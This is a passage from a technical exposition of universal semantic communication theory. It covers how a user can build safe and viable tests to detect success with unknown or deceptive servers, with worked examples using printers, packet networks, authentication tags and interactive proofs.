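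One-shot goals have no such loophole, because the run ends when the user stops. The theorem then applies even to the test that always approves. If a one-shot user succeeds with every helpful server, this test is safe for it with all of those servers and therefore, by the theorem, with all servers. So the user almost never stops without reaching the goal, whatever server it meets. If a server ignores it, the user has to keep trying indefinitely unless it can reach the goal alone.

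The allowance for error must also be the same for every server. For one-shot goals, the allowance μ(n) only has to be negligible, so it can be large up to any given size. A hybrid misleads the user only when the user's messages are short, so if larger tasks need longer messages, it misleads the user only on tasks up to a certain size. If each server could have its own μ(n), a designer could choose one large enough to allow the test's errors with the hybrid at all of those sizes. The test could then count as safe with each helpful server separately, even though for every task size some helpful server would make it fail.

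The hybrid counts as helpful only if the allowed user strategies include padded ones. They usually do, because a given hybrid requires a fixed number of extra bits per message, and an efficient strategy stays efficient with that much padding. A strict limit on message length can prevent padding. In the printer example, a user couldn't send 17 bits over a connection that carries only 8 at a time. But the limit gives little protection, because another hybrid could wait for a code spread over several short messages, if the goal leaves time to send it.

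The theorem is stated for a U that succeeds with S, but it also holds if any other allowed strategy V succeeds with S, provided the padded versions of V are also allowed. This is because the hybrid then helps a padded V while it deceives U. The theorem therefore also covers the tests of strategies that fail with every server.

Finally, the class must contain the hybrids. In *Universal Semantic Communication II*, Juba and Sudan give a condition that guarantees this, which they call semantic closure. Take any server A in the class, any translation f that a computer can carry out and reverse with very little memory, and any other server A′ that itself needs very little memory. The class is semantically closed if it always contains the server that

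- understands messages in the range of f, and answers them as A would, in translation;
- answers all other messages as A′ would.

Padding is one such translation. Juba and Sudan prove that for the usual sets of user strategies, the class of all helpful servers is semantically closed, because any user whom A helps can be adapted to the new server by translating the user's messages and the server's replies. So a designer who requires only that servers be helpful includes the hybrids in the class.

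Assuming that servers have limited computing power doesn't exclude them either, even if the original deceiver S\* was immensely powerful. Juba and Sudan point out for the one-shot case that only a finite part of the deceiver's behaviour matters, so a hybrid can store that part as a table of ready-made replies.

### Classes without hybrids

Suppose the designer of the "OK" test knows that every printer the user might meet replies "error" to any message it can't print correctly, perhaps because all the manufacturers follow one standard for error messages. Then the class contains none of the hybrids described above, and the "OK" test is safe. To conclude this, the designer needs to know how the printers react to messages they weren't built to handle, not just that each printer works for somebody.

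Some restrictions on the class don't give such knowledge. One example is the restriction to memoryless servers, which keep no record from one round to the next. A hybrid of two memoryless servers is also memoryless, because it only has to check the length of the current message. The proof therefore works within this smaller class, so a test that is strongly safe with every helpful memoryless server is strongly safe with every memoryless server, helpful or not. The restriction may still make a test much easier to build, but the designer can't ignore the unhelpful servers in the class.

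Juba and Sudan give an example where excluding the hybrids makes a test possible. The user wants to know whether a server is computationally weak or strong. Weak servers run within a time limit t(n) and have a description of at most k(n) bits, where k(n) grows only as fast as log n. This limit on length prevents them from storing a table of ready answers. Strong servers can help with every problem that a certain standard type of computer can solve in t(n) + t′(n) steps, meaning that for each problem, some user strategy with running time t′(n) gets the right answers with the server's help. The designer assumes that every server is either weak or strong in this sense.

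The user sets a task that no weak server can help with:

1. List all programs up to a certain length, again proportional to log n, so that the list is short enough to go through.
2. Run each program for at most t(n) + t′(n) steps.
3. Require the jth answer to be the opposite of the jth output of the jth program.

A weak server and a short user strategy can together be written as one program on this list. If they solved the task, that program would have to give the opposite of its own output, which is impossible. The user therefore tries out every short strategy with the server. If one of them solves the task, the user concludes that the server is strong, and if all of them fail, that it is weak. (For simplicity, the goal lets the user off if the strategy it would need is too long to be among those it tries.)

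A "strong" verdict is correct for any server, in the sense that no weak server could have produced the evidence, but a "weak" verdict is correct only because of the designer's assumption. For example, a hybrid server might answer ordinary messages poorly but answer very well when messages have so much padding that no strategy can send them within time t′(n). The user would wrongly call it weak. The assumption excludes this server because it is neither weak nor strong by Juba and Sudan's definitions. They note that the class isn't semantically closed and attribute the user's success to this.

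They also explain why the assumption can't be dropped. Some server might send exactly the same messages as a weak one while taking far longer to compute them. That server isn't weak by the definition, but no user could tell the two apart from their messages. A designer who wants to judge ability therefore has to assume that able servers will show it in their messages, which is a strong assumption to make about an unfamiliar server.

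### Guarded helpfulness

Whether a server is helpful depends only on the server, the goal and the allowed user strategies. Whether the user can rely on that help also depends on which other servers it might be dealing with. Guarded helpfulness takes this into account, because Goldreich and colleagues define it relative to a class of servers C. A server S is helpful in a C-guarded way if some allowed strategy U has a test U′ that is

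- strongly viable with U and S, and
- weakly safe with U and every server in C.

When S itself belongs to C, this implies ordinary helpfulness, since safety and viability together guarantee success.

Adding a server to C can destroy guarded helpfulness, even if S stays the same and the new server is also helpful. This happens with two printers that give no feedback, where printer 0 prints each bit as sent and printer 1 prints the opposite bit.

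If C contains only printer 0, then printer 0 is helpful in a guarded way. The strategy can pass each bit on unchanged, and the test can always approve because there are no failures to detect. Printer 0 loses this property if C also contains printer 1. With printer 0, any strategy whose test is viable and safe gets only finitely many rejections, so it prints correctly from some round on. The user can't tell the printers apart, so with printer 1 the test gives the same verdicts, but every bit that came out right now comes out wrong. The test therefore rejects only finitely often during a run that fails, so it isn't even weakly safe. By symmetry, printer 1 isn't helpful in a guarded way either.

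| Servers the user might meet | Is printer 0 helpful? | Is it helpful in a guarded way? |
|---|---|---|
| Printer 0 only | yes | yes |
| Printers 0 and 1, no feedback | yes | no |
| Printers 0 and 1, world reports misprints | yes | yes |

The definition doesn't require S to belong to C, so a designer can keep two lists, one of servers the user should be able to use and one of servers the user might encounter. For each server on the first list, there must be a strategy with a viable test. Servers on the second list can be useless, as long as they can't fool the tests. Adding servers to the second list can make the designer's work harder but never easier.

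While the second list is short, adding a single server can make a safe test much harder to design. For example, adding one hybrid to a list of printers that report their errors makes the "OK" test unsafe, so the designer has to find other evidence, such as images from a camera pointed at the paper tray. Once the list contains all helpful servers, and the designer wants the stricter form of strong safety to limit the number of errors, the theorem implies that further additions require no new safeguards, because the tests already withstand deliberate attackers. Juba concludes that, for goals that involve processing information, a user that has to be compatible with a sufficiently diverse set of servers needs cryptographic techniques, even if nobody is attacking it.

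If the world reports the referee's verdict after every round, the second list no longer matters. The user reads the verdict without relying on the server, so the same test is strongly safe with every server. Goldreich and colleagues show that every helpful server is then helpful in a guarded way, however large C is.

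## Deciding whether the goal needs a test and whether one can exist

Before building a test, a designer needs to know whether the goal requires one and whether any test could be safe and viable for the chosen servers. For a one-shot goal, a user can't succeed across a server class unless such a test exists. For some endless goals, the user can succeed without ever learning whether it is succeeding.

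### One-shot goals always need a test

Theorem 2.25 of Juba's thesis settles the question for one-shot goals. Juba restates it informally in the later survey:

**Theorem.** For any one-shot goal and any server class, a universal user exists if and only if some test is both safe and viable with every server in the class.

A test is viable with a server if at least one user strategy passes it there. One half of the theorem is that a test is enough, because a user can try one strategy after another until one passes. The other half is that a test is necessary, which Goldreich and colleagues prove by taking the user's own decision to stop as the test.

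Let U be a universal user. U decides from its current state whether to stop, so the designer can define a test U′ that returns 1 if U is about to stop and 0 otherwise. Because U is universal, it stops with the goal met with probability at least 1 − μ(n), whichever server in the class it faces. This holds for every behaviour of the world and every allowed starting state of size n. Both properties follow:

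- **Viability:** U′ approves whenever U stops, so it approves with probability at least 1 − μ(n).
- **Safety:** U′ approves a failure only if U stops with the goal unmet, which happens with probability at most μ(n).

A user that must stop has to know, in a sense, that it has succeeded. It can't take back a decision to stop, and it also fails if it never stops, so it has to stop almost always, and almost only after success. Anyone who saw it stop, and knew that its server came from the class, could therefore conclude that the goal was met. The user decides to stop based on its own state, so that state must already contain enough information to support this conclusion.

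A one-shot goal always needs a test, but it needs feedback only when knowledge of the class isn't enough. Suppose the user has one bit to print and the class contains only a printer that prints each bit as sent. The user can send the bit, wait until the printer has had time to print it, and stop. Using a clock as the test is safe here because the designer already knows what the printer will do. It would be unsafe if the class also contained a printer that flips bits.

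The test U′ applies to a single strategy. In an earlier version of the theorem, Juba and Sudan build one test for a whole set of strategies. While the user follows some strategy V, the test runs a copy of the universal user on the same incoming messages and coin tosses. It approves if V has sent exactly what the copy would have sent, up to the point where the copy stops. The server and the world then receive the same messages from V as they would from the universal user, so V leaves the world in the same state, and the goal is almost certainly met. The user must have enough resources to run the copy. Juba and Sudan show that it does if the allowed strategies are all polynomial-time strategies, or all polynomial-time strategies that use very little memory.

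This test is impractical. It rejects any strategy that reaches the goal differently from the universal user, even one that takes far fewer rounds, and a designer would need a universal user to build it. The result is useful for proving impossibility. If no test is both safe and viable for the class, then no user can be universal for it, however well it learns languages or how long it searches.

### Endless goals and the test that always approves

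A user with an endless goal never has to commit itself by stopping. Goldreich and colleagues point out that such a user can take risks, acting on a guess about the server and changing course if the guess turns out to be wrong. A one-shot user may have to wait forever to be certain enough to stop.

The proof above constructs a test from the decision to stop, so it does not apply when there is no such decision. A universal user still has a test in a formal sense, the one that always approves. This test is weakly safe because the user's runs fail with probability 0.

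But the user learns nothing from this test, and the designer can't conclude from its existence that the user must receive some kind of evidence. Juba therefore says that the characterization of one-shot goals doesn't carry over to endless ones.

Goldreich and colleagues remark that strong safety doesn't seem to follow from universality, because strong safety requires a bound fixed in advance, while achieving an endless goal only requires the failures to end at some point. In the secret-number game, for instance, a test that keeps approving while the guesses are wrong will allow more errors than any fixed limit if the secret is large enough.

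This difficulty arises only under the stricter form of strong safety. The milder form makes an exception for any run that eventually succeeds, so the always-approving test satisfies it.

It would pass even the stricter form if the universal user's expected number of errors had the same limit for every server, because the chance of exceeding several times that limit would be small and the designer could choose B(n) accordingly. But no universal user can have such a limit when the class contains all helpful servers, the allowed strategies include padded ones, and the user makes no progress on the goal without help. If one did, the theorem on hybrid servers would imply that the always-approving test is strongly safe with every server, including one that never sends anything, which is false for such a goal.

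### Forgiving goals

Goldreich and colleagues show that a universal user can achieve the lenient goals mentioned earlier without any feedback. These goals require only that the right output reach the world at some point in each session. Here the world sends the user a message x, the right output is f(x) for some fixed function f, and the user decides when the session ends.

The goal isn't trivial, since a server that does nothing never achieves it. But because wrong messages are free, the user can try several strategies on the same x. It puts all the allowed strategies in a list U₁, U₂, U₃, … and in session i does the following:

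1. It gives x to U₁ as if a session were just beginning, and passes messages between U₁ and the server.
2. When U₁ announces that its session is over, the user keeps the announcement from the world and starts U₂ on the same x.
3. It continues in this way up to Uᵢ, then tells the world that the session has ended.

Suppose the strategy Uⱼ succeeds with the actual server in every session, whatever state the server starts in. From session j onward, the user runs Uⱼ in every session. Strategies that ran earlier in the same session may have changed the server's state, but Uⱼ still works, so f(x) arrives every time and at most j − 1 sessions fail.

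In an invented example, a printer reads only format 3 and prints a page of gibberish for any other format. Strategy Uₖ sends the document in format k. The user can't see the paper and gets no information about the result from the printer or the world.

| Session | Document | Formats tried | What the printer produces | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 page of gibberish | failure |
| 2 | B | 1, 2 | 2 pages of gibberish | failure |
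| 3 | C | 1, 2, 3 | 2 pages of gibberish, then C | success |
| 4 | D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 pages of gibberish, D, 1 more page of gibberish | success |

Every session from the third onward succeeds, but the user never learns that format 3 is the right one, so in session 1,000 it still tries 1,000 formats and gets 999 pages of gibberish along with the document. The first 1,000 sessions take 500,500 print jobs, whereas a user that knew the format would need 1,000.

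The number of jobs depends on how many sessions have passed, not on the document's size, so sessions grow longer without limit even if every document is one page. If the referee counted a verdict still undecided after B(n) rounds as an error, every session from some point on would contain errors. The user achieves the goal in the original sense but makes infinitely many errors by the stricter measure.

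The user can slow this growth by extending its list less often. For instance, in session i it could try as many formats as i has binary digits, which is only 10 in session 1,000. But if the printer reads format 20, the first success comes in session 524,288 instead of session 20. The user can't stop extending the list altogether, because the format it needs may be the next one.

With some helpful servers, even the right strategy can fail in the first few sessions. To allow for this, Goldreich and colleagues have the user run each of the first i strategies i times in session i, all on the same x. If Uⱼ can fail only in its first m sessions with the server, then only the first j − 1 or m real sessions can fail, whichever number is larger. This takes i² runs in session i, or about 334 million runs over the first 1,000 sessions.

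This requires a single m that works for every starting state of the server. Ordinary helpfulness guarantees only that each run has finitely many failures, and the number may vary between runs. The server might then need two trial runs in one session, 20 in the next and 200 in the one after, always more than the user has allowed for.

The designer should also make sure that every strategy on the list ends its session. A strategy that waits forever for a reply would stop the user from reaching the next one, and the real session would never end. Giving each strategy a time limit, for example one that depends on the length of x, prevents this.

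The same printing goal is much harder if there is only one document to print. If the printer must read one of 50 known formats, the user can try all 50 and stop, using a count of the formats tried as its test. If there are infinitely many possible formats, no universal user exists, at least if the same small limit on the chance of failure must hold for every printer. The user sees the same thing whichever printer it faces, so its decision to stop can't depend on the printer. It stops after trying finitely many formats, and some printers need one it hasn't tried. When there are endless documents, the user never has to decide that it has tried enough, because it can always try more formats on the next document.

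The goal must also be forgiving. If a session fails whenever a page of gibberish comes out, this user fails in every session after the first. If two printers need opposite inputs and give no feedback, no other user can do better than guess.

Juba's thesis describes sensing as "almost always sufficient, usually necessary" for universal users. His 2013 survey gives no general condition that separates the endless goals that need feedback from those that don't. A designer can often decide a particular case by checking whether a wrong attempt spoils the session. If it doesn't, trying everything may be enough. If it does, the user needs feedback when two servers in the class look the same to the user but require different behaviour.

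A designer may want feedback even where a universal user can do without it. In the example above, a user that could see the paper tray would settle on format 3 in the first session and never print gibberish again.

### When no server can help

If the designer can't find a test, it may be because the goal is impossible. For example, the goal might be to guess the world's coin toss in every round when nobody learns the result in time.

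A run succeeds only if there is some round T after which every guess is right. The probability of guessing the next k tosses correctly is 1/2ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows, so for any particular T, the probability that every later guess is right is 0. There are only countably many values of T, so the probability that any of them works is also 0. The server can't help because it has no access to the tosses either.

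Juba and Sudan describe a one-shot version in which the server tosses a coin to choose between two states and the user has to name the state. Any guess is wrong with probability at least 1/2. If neither party uses randomness, the user may do worse, because a server that can compute the user's guess can always enter the other state.

The designer can recognize this kind of failure by imagining a user that knows exactly how the server works. If even that user can't achieve the goal with any server, misunderstanding isn't the problem. In that case no safe test can be viable, because a test that was both safe and viable would guarantee success.

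The designer then has to change the goal or how the parties are connected. In the coin example, Goldreich and colleagues have the world send the server the result and have the referee compare the user's message with the toss from two rounds earlier. A suitable server can then pass on each result in time, and the user succeeds with probability 1. Both changes are necessary because the server must learn the result and have time to pass it on before the user's answer is due.

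The designer can also lower the standard for success. Goldreich and colleagues let the designer choose how to measure success, and they mention a user who would be happy with a printer that makes mistakes at a small constant rate.

### When the user can't recognize success

In other cases every server is helpful and the user still can't succeed. Juba and Sudan note that helpfulness may mean very little when the goal is to tell computationally weak servers from strong ones. Every server is helpful for this goal, because a user that always says "weak" or one that always says "strong" will be right about it. The only difficulty is choosing which answer to give.

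To find out whether a goal has this problem, the designer can take a helpful server S and consider each strategy that succeeds with it. If some other server in the class could send that strategy the same messages while the goal goes unmet, any test that accepts the successful run also accepts the failed one. If this is true of every strategy that succeeds with S, no safe test is viable with S. The same holds if the messages differ but the user can't compute the difference. This happens when an efficient user wants answers to problems outside PSPACE from any server that can supply them.

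Juba gives a practical example based on the Internet Protocol (IP), which carries packets of data across networks. Suppose a network changes its packet format, and a device built for the old format has to work out the new one by itself. The network is the server, and it is helpful because a device that knew the new format could use it without difficulty. But IP doesn't confirm that a packet has arrived, and the device gets no indication of whether it has decoded an incoming packet correctly. If the goal is to send and decode single packets reliably, the theorem for one-shot goals implies that no device can achieve it for an unknown format with IP alone.

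Juba's solution adds evidence and narrows the class of networks. The evidence that sending worked comes from the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which usually runs on top of IP and already has the receiver acknowledge what it gets. A device can use an acknowledgement only if it can decode it, so the remaining problem is verifying decoding.

This would be impossible if the new format could be any mapping from packets to contents, so Juba assumes that a short "patch" program, working in a single pass with limited memory, can convert the old format to the new one. The two devices share a randomly chosen hash function, which the sender uses to compute a short tag to attach to each message. A device that decodes with the wrong patch gets a wrong message, and the probability that the tag matches anyway is exponentially small. The tag's length must grow in proportion to the combined length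 of the messages, the encoder's memory and the patches, so no fixed length would be enough without a limit on the memory and the patches. An optional security extension to IP already includes essentially this kind of tag.

When more evidence isn't available, the designer can replace the goal with one the user can check. Juba and Sudan do this for a user that wants to learn something interesting from a server no more powerful than itself. No test can measure interest directly, so they ask for a theorem with a proof that the user couldn't easily have found alone. The test first checks the proof. It then runs an efficient search for a proof, using the user's own program and what the user had in memory when it stated the theorem. The test approves only if the search fails, which rules out theorems the user could have proved without the server.

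The replacement leaves out part of what the user wanted, because a theorem can be hard to prove and still be dull. Sometimes there is no obvious replacement. In Turing's test, an examiner has to tell a computer from a human by talking to both, and Juba and Sudan don't see how to turn this goal into a condition that the examiner could verify.

### When a test is safe only for a narrower class

A designer may also find a test that is safe with many servers, but not with all those the user might meet. The packet test, for example, is safe if a simple patch describes the new format, but may not be if the network's operators adopt something more complicated. Similarly, tests that compare a server's answers to several questions may be safe only if the server can't remember its earlier answers.

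The designer can keep such a test if they have good grounds for excluding the other servers. For example, packet formats are usually simple because equipment has to process them quickly, and Juba relies on a similar observation. Showing that every server is helpful isn't enough, because that doesn't exclude hybrids. Sometimes the designer can enforce the restriction instead of assuming it, for instance by resetting a server before each question so that it retains no information from earlier ones.

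If the restriction is wrong, the user gets no warning. A designer who can't justify the restriction can instead make the test require stronger evidence, such as a proof with every answer. This excludes honest servers that can't supply that evidence.

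## Building the test from feedback about the world

A test is easiest to build when the user gets feedback from the world on its progress. The user with two possible printers got such feedback on each printed bit. Goldreich and colleagues define goals with such feedback in general terms and show that the user then needs no other evidence, whatever the server does.

### When the world reports the verdict

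Their definition requires that the running verdict be success or failure in every round, never undecided, and that the first bit of the world's message to the user be that verdict. The test approves if the bit is 1 and rejects if it is 0.

A designer can often convert a goal with undecided rounds into this form. It requires a known limit, B(n), on how long the verdict may stay undecided in a successful run. The world counts the undecided rounds in a row. It reports failure if the verdict is failure or the count has reached B(n), and success otherwise. If a print job may take up to 30 rounds, for example, the world reports success while the job is in progress, and failure if the page comes out wrong or isn't finished in time. (The formula Goldreich and colleagues give for this in a footnote reports success whenever the count is below the limit, even in a round where the verdict is failure.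 This is presumably a slip.)

If any round fails, the world's next message contains a 0, and the test then rejects with certainty. A hostile server can't prevent this, so the test satisfies the strictest version of strong safety for any server and any user strategy.

Viability seems just as simple to show. The test rejects one round after each time the referee reports a failure, and a successful run has only finitely many failures. So if some allowed strategy succeeds with a server, the test rejects that strategy only finitely often. Goldreich and colleagues use this to argue that, for such goals, every helpful server is helpful in a guarded way. They also conclude that a universal user exists for any class of helpful servers, as long as a program can list the allowed strategies one by one.

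This argument has a gap. Guarded helpfulness requires strong viability, which bounds how long the rejections may last, while robust achievement only guarantees that the failures eventually end. The proof sets the bound to 1, as if a suitable strategy never failed after the start. Even an ordinary printer doesn't meet that bound, because a wrong bit may be in transit when the user switches to the right strategy.

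The gap does no harm if each server has some limit on how long a suitable strategy keeps failing, whatever state the server starts in. The user doesn't need to know the limit. It can go through its list of strategies repeatedly, tolerating failures for longer on each pass, until it tolerates them long enough to stay with a suitable strategy.

Without such a limit, the conclusion can be false, as an example with two printers shows. Printer A starts working once it has received format A for a certain number of pages in a row. Each time the user sends anything else, printer A sets a new number, which may be larger. Printer B does the same with format B. Both are helpful, since a user that sticks to the right format always gets through the waiting period. A user that doesn't know which printer it has, and has received only reports of failure, can either keep switching formats or settle on one.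 If it keeps switching, printer A's waiting periods can outlast every one of the user's attempts with format A. If it settles on one format for good, it fails forever with the other printer. So for every user there is a helpful printer of this kind that it can't use, even though the world reports every verdict correctly. A designer who relies on reported verdicts should therefore check that the servers are helpful and that they recover within a bounded time.

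### When the world shows its state

Sometimes the world lets the user see what is happening instead of reporting a verdict. Goldreich and colleagues call a world transparent if it sends the user its entire state after each round. The user can then work out the verdict from that state, and the same conclusions follow. The only additional requirement is the computing power to do this. In practice the user needs to see only the part of the state that determines the verdict, such as the requested document and the page in the tray.

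A transparent world can be more useful than one that only reports verdicts. In the secret-number game, a user that hears only "right" or "wrong" and tries the numbers in order fails 999 times if the secret number is 1,000. If the world is transparent, the user reads the number from the world's state and fails at most once.

For other goals, transparency doesn't help. Suppose the world sends the user hard yes-or-no questions and the referee checks the answers. The world's state contains only the question and the user's answer, both of which the user already has. To compute the verdict, the user would have to solve the question, and a user that could do that wouldn't need the server. The world could report the verdict instead, but only if something in it already has the answers. Otherwise the evidence has to come from the server.

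### Why the server must not control the reports

The safety of these tests depends on an assumption in the model. A party's strategy can change only its own state and outgoing messages, and the world has a separate channel to the user, so the server can't alter, delay or invent the world's reports.

Many real systems lack such a channel. The message that a page has printed usually comes from the printer, and confirmation that a parcel has arrived comes from the company that was supposed to deliver it. In the model, the world sends its report to the server, and the server passes it on. A dishonest server can then replace every failure report with a success report, so the test is no longer safe.

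An honest server can do the same damage if it uses a different language. For example, printer 0 might print each bit as sent and relay the world's reports unchanged, while printer 1 prints the opposite of each bit and flips the reports.

| The user sends the bit | Printer | Verdict | Report the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0 | success | 1 |
| unchanged | 1 | failure | 1 (a flipped 0) |
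| flipped | 0 | failure | 0 |
| flipped | 1 | success | 0 (a flipped 1) |

Whatever the user sends, both printers return the same report, even though neither is designed to deceive. The user is therefore no better off than with no feedback.

The designer can restore the test with authentication. Suppose the user shares a secret key with a sensor in the world, such as a camera over the paper tray. The sensor adds the round number and a tag to each report. The tag is a short string computed from the key, the round number and the verdict. The user recomputes the tag and approves only if it matches. A server without the key can't turn a failure report into a success report, because it can't compute the new tag. The round number prevents the server from resending a genuine success report after later failures.

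A server can still withhold reports, so the test has to treat a missing report as a failure. This preserves safety but reduces viability somewhat, because a printer that prints perfectly but never passes on reports is helpful and still can't pass the test. Printers that relay reports in an unfamiliar code are less of a problem, because the user can try one decoding after another until a matching tag shows that it has found the right one.

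The new test is safe only with servers that can't forge tags. A server that guesses a 64-bit tag at random is right about once in 18 billion billion attempts. For an endless goal, a tag of fixed length is enough, since a lucky guess causes one false approval and the test soon rejects again. In a one-shot goal, a single false approval makes the user stop, so the tag must get longer as n grows to keep the chance of a lucky guess negligible. Most practical schemes also assume that the server lacks the computing power to work out the key from the tags it has seen.

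The definitions create a further difficulty because safety has to hold from every state of the system, including those in which the server's memory already contains the key. Read literally, this makes every test based on a stored key unsafe. Goldreich and colleagues point out that, in practice, the only states that matter are those an earlier run could have produced, and they provide a refined definition that covers a chosen set of starting states. A designer can use it to exclude the states in which the server has the key. This exclusion is justified only if no strategy the user might try ever sends the key to the server.

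A tag also proves only which sensor sent the report. If the server can put a photograph of a perfect page in front of the camera, the camera will authenticate a false report.

### When the user sees only part of the world

In Juba's warehouse example, where the robot's software is the server, the user's sensors may not see the delivery point. Suppose a stack of crates is in the way. An image without the goods could mean that the robot delivered them behind the crates or that it lost them. A safe test can't approve in either case, so the user must also have the robot move the crates. The strategy "deliver the goods, then clear the view" makes the test viable, even though the test never approves "deliver the goods and stop".

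Some helpful robots can't meet this requirement. If a robot can carry the goods but not the crates, the user can achieve the goal with it but may never find out. The designer can fix this without changing the robot, by moving the camera or choosing a delivery point in plain view.

If another robot signals the delivery instead and runs independently of the server, it is part of the world and works like an extra sensor. But if the same software controls both robots, the signal is another message from the server, and the test is safe only with servers that never send it falsely.

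The referee judges the state at the moment the user stops, but the latest image is always slightly old. The robot might remove the goods after the camera photographs them, or knock them over while clearing the crates. So the image is safe evidence only if the goods stay in place until the user stops. The designer could install a delivery bay that locks when full, or change the goal so that goods count as delivered once they reach the bay.

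In other cases the user gets accurate feedback, but only some of the time. For example, an inspector might check one page in ten, chosen at random, and report any misprint to the user. The printer can't tell which pages the inspector will check. The test rejects whenever a report arrives. On average, the printer makes ten misprints up to and including the first one the inspector catches. If the printer makes infinitely many misprints, the inspector catches infinitely many, so the test is weakly safe.

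However, the test isn't strongly safe with every printer. Suppose a printer spoils one page in a million forever. After each misprint, the test has a 10% chance of rejecting, and it has no further chance until the next misprint a million pages later. Strong safety requires at least a 2/3 chance of rejection within a fixed number of rounds, and for any such number, some printer goes longer between misprints. The user still expects only ten misprints by the first rejection, as with any other printer. A designer who cares more about the number of spoiled pages than the time between them can reasonably accept this test.

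### When the verdict arrives late

Goldreich and colleagues also consider a world that reports every verdict after a delay of Δ rounds. If Δ depends only on the size n, the test remains strongly safe, with a bound of about Δ. The delay leads to more errors, because the user keeps using a bad strategy until the report arrives.

For example, suppose the user sends one page per round, the printer reads only format 3, and the report on each page arrives four rounds later. The user tries the formats in order.

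| Rounds | Format | Result | Reports that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 | 4 failures | none |
| 5–8 | 2 | 4 failures | failures on pages 1–4 |
| 9–12 | 3 | 4 successes | failures on pages 5–8 |
| 13 onwards | 3 | successes | successes on pages 9 onwards |

The user switches to format 2 when the report on page 1 arrives in round 5, and to format 3 when the report on page 5 arrives in round 9. In between, it ignores reports on pages it sent before the switch, as the user with two printers does. If the delay varied, each report would need a page number so the user could tell which to ignore.

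The user makes 8 errors, which is 2Δ. With a delay of 1,000 rounds, the user would make 2,000 errors, or 19,000 if the printer needed format 20.

A user that knows there are only 20 possible formats can spoil fewer pages by cycling through them, one per page, while it waits. With a delay of 1,000 rounds, the report on the first successful page arrives by round 1,020, when the user has spoiled at most 969 pages. This works only if one page is enough to test a format, so it can fail if the printer needs several pages to adjust after each change. Without other evidence, the user can't do much better. If all 20 formats are equally likely to be correct, it will spoil 950 of the first 1,000 pages on average whatever it does, because no report has arrived yet.

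In Goldreich and colleagues' example, Δ may be exponential in n, while the user's other tests react within a much smaller bound B(n). A user that waits for the reports may make on the order of Δ errors, while one that relies on the faster tests makes on the order of B(n). If Δ is 2ⁿ and B(n) is n², then for n = 30 that is about a billion errors compared with 900, apart from constant factors. An indirect test that reacts quickly can therefore be better than direct access to the referee's verdict.

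The designer can also combine a fast test with the late reports, so that the combined test approves only when both do. The combined test is safe with any server for which at least one of the two is safe. It is viable with a server if a single strategy can satisfy both tests with that server. For example, if the fast test is safe only with ordinary printers, the late reports still reveal failures with other printers, though more pages are spoiled first.

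For a one-shot goal, a late report may do no harm beyond delay. If the user can try again and success lasts once achieved, the user can wait for the report on each attempt before deciding whether to stop.

### A network stack that patches itself

The most developed example of such a test is Juba's design for a device that works out a new packet format by itself. The design responds to the internet's move from version 4 of the Internet Protocol to version 6, which network operators handled by running both versions side by side. Juba objects that every such change makes networks more complicated, and that older devices still can't communicate with newer ones that support only version 6. Owners can't be expected to upgrade every connected household object by hand, and devices that accept patches over the network are exposed to attack. A self-patching network stack (the software that prepares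 and reads packets) would find the patch without help.

The goal is to keep delivering messages after the change, when the network may drop or misdeliver packets in the old format. The network is the server, and the device at the other end is part of the world. The user can reach that device only through the network, so any news of a delivery passes through the server.

The test checks the tags on incoming packets and the acknowledgements of outgoing packets. A matching tag is evidence that the device's candidate patch decodes correctly, and an acknowledgement with a matching tag is evidence that the device is also encoding correctly.

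IPsec, the optional security extension, uses such tags to protect packets against tampering. Juba's device needs them even if nobody is attacking it, because a wrong patch can turn one message into another just as a forger can. The ordinary checksum in internet packets isn't enough, because it is essentially a sum of 16-bit blocks and doesn't depend on their order. A patch that wrongly swapped two blocks of every message would always pass the check. The devices' shared hash function would almost certainly catch the error, but the devices have to agree on it before the format changes, since afterwards they may have no way to exchange it.

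The tags in Juba's proof are long because the guarantee has to cover every possible message, every state of the encoder's memory and every wrong patch at once. Suppose that together these take L bits to describe, so that there are at most 2ᴸ combinations. If a tag of ℓ bits misses each one with probability 2⁻ˡ, where l stands for ℓ, the probability that it misses any of them is at most 2ᴸ/2ˡ. With messages of 1,000 bits, a memory of 50 bits and patches of 150 bits, L is 1,200. A tag of 1,240 bits then brings the risk below one in a trillion, but it is longer than the message it protects. (These sizes are invented.)

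A missing acknowledgement doesn't show that the patch is wrong, because networks lose some packets even in the right format. If 1% of packets go unacknowledged, a test that rejects after every missing acknowledgement will keep rejecting the right patch about once every hundred packets, so it isn't viable. Sending each message up to five times reduces this to about one message in 10 billion if the losses are independent, but an endless run still contains infinitely many rejections. Juba therefore suggests treating the choice of patch as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with varying rewards. The device can then favour the patches that work most often instead of discarding one after a single failure.

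Juba (2011) announced the protocol in a two-page paper, *Reliable end-user communication under a changing packet network protocol*. According to the announcement, the protocol guarantees delivery under any new format that a short, efficient function can produce from the old packets. The result concerns a design, and Juba's 2013 survey reports no measurements of a working system. Juba explains there that performance seems to depend crucially on how the designer encodes the patches, which Juba treats as a separate problem, and that the theory's search methods were still too slow for extensive experiments to be worthwhile. Juba's publication list, *Papers*, runs to 2026 and contains no later paper on the network stack.

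## Building the test from proofs supplied by the server

When a user wants the answer to a problem it can't solve, and the world can't tell it whether its answer is right, the evidence has to come from the server. The world gives the user a question x, the user replies 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and the referee compares the reply with the correct answer, D(x). The evidence has to expose a server that lies, because a test that is safe with all helpful servers is also safe with every other server.

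Some answers come with evidence that is easy to check. Suppose the question is whether a van can visit 50 addresses in under 300 kilometres. If the server answers "yes", it can send a route, and the user only has to add up the distances. If it answers "no", it has no route to send, and checking every possible route would take far too long. Interactive proofs let the user check many answers like this "no" by asking the server questions it couldn't have predicted.

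### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof is a conversation about a claim that both sides know. The prover, whose computing power has no limit, tries to convince the verifier that the claim is true. The verifier can toss coins but has to finish in polynomial time. Arvind, Kobler and Schuler, in *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems*, require two things:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, some prover makes the verifier accept with probability greater than 3/4.
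- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, every prover makes the verifier accept with probability less than 1/4.

The exact numbers hardly matter, because the verifier can repeat the conversation with fresh coin flips and take the majority verdict. After 101 repetitions, the chance that this verdict is wrong is below one in a million. If the number of repetitions grows with the length of the claim, the chance becomes negligible, as a one-shot goal requires.

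Completeness needs only one prover to succeed, while soundness covers all of them. Viability and safety differ in the same way.

### Safety from soundness, viability from completeness

To turn a proof into a test, the designer puts the verifier inside the user. The rest of the user's strategy plays the prover together with the server. It has two parts:

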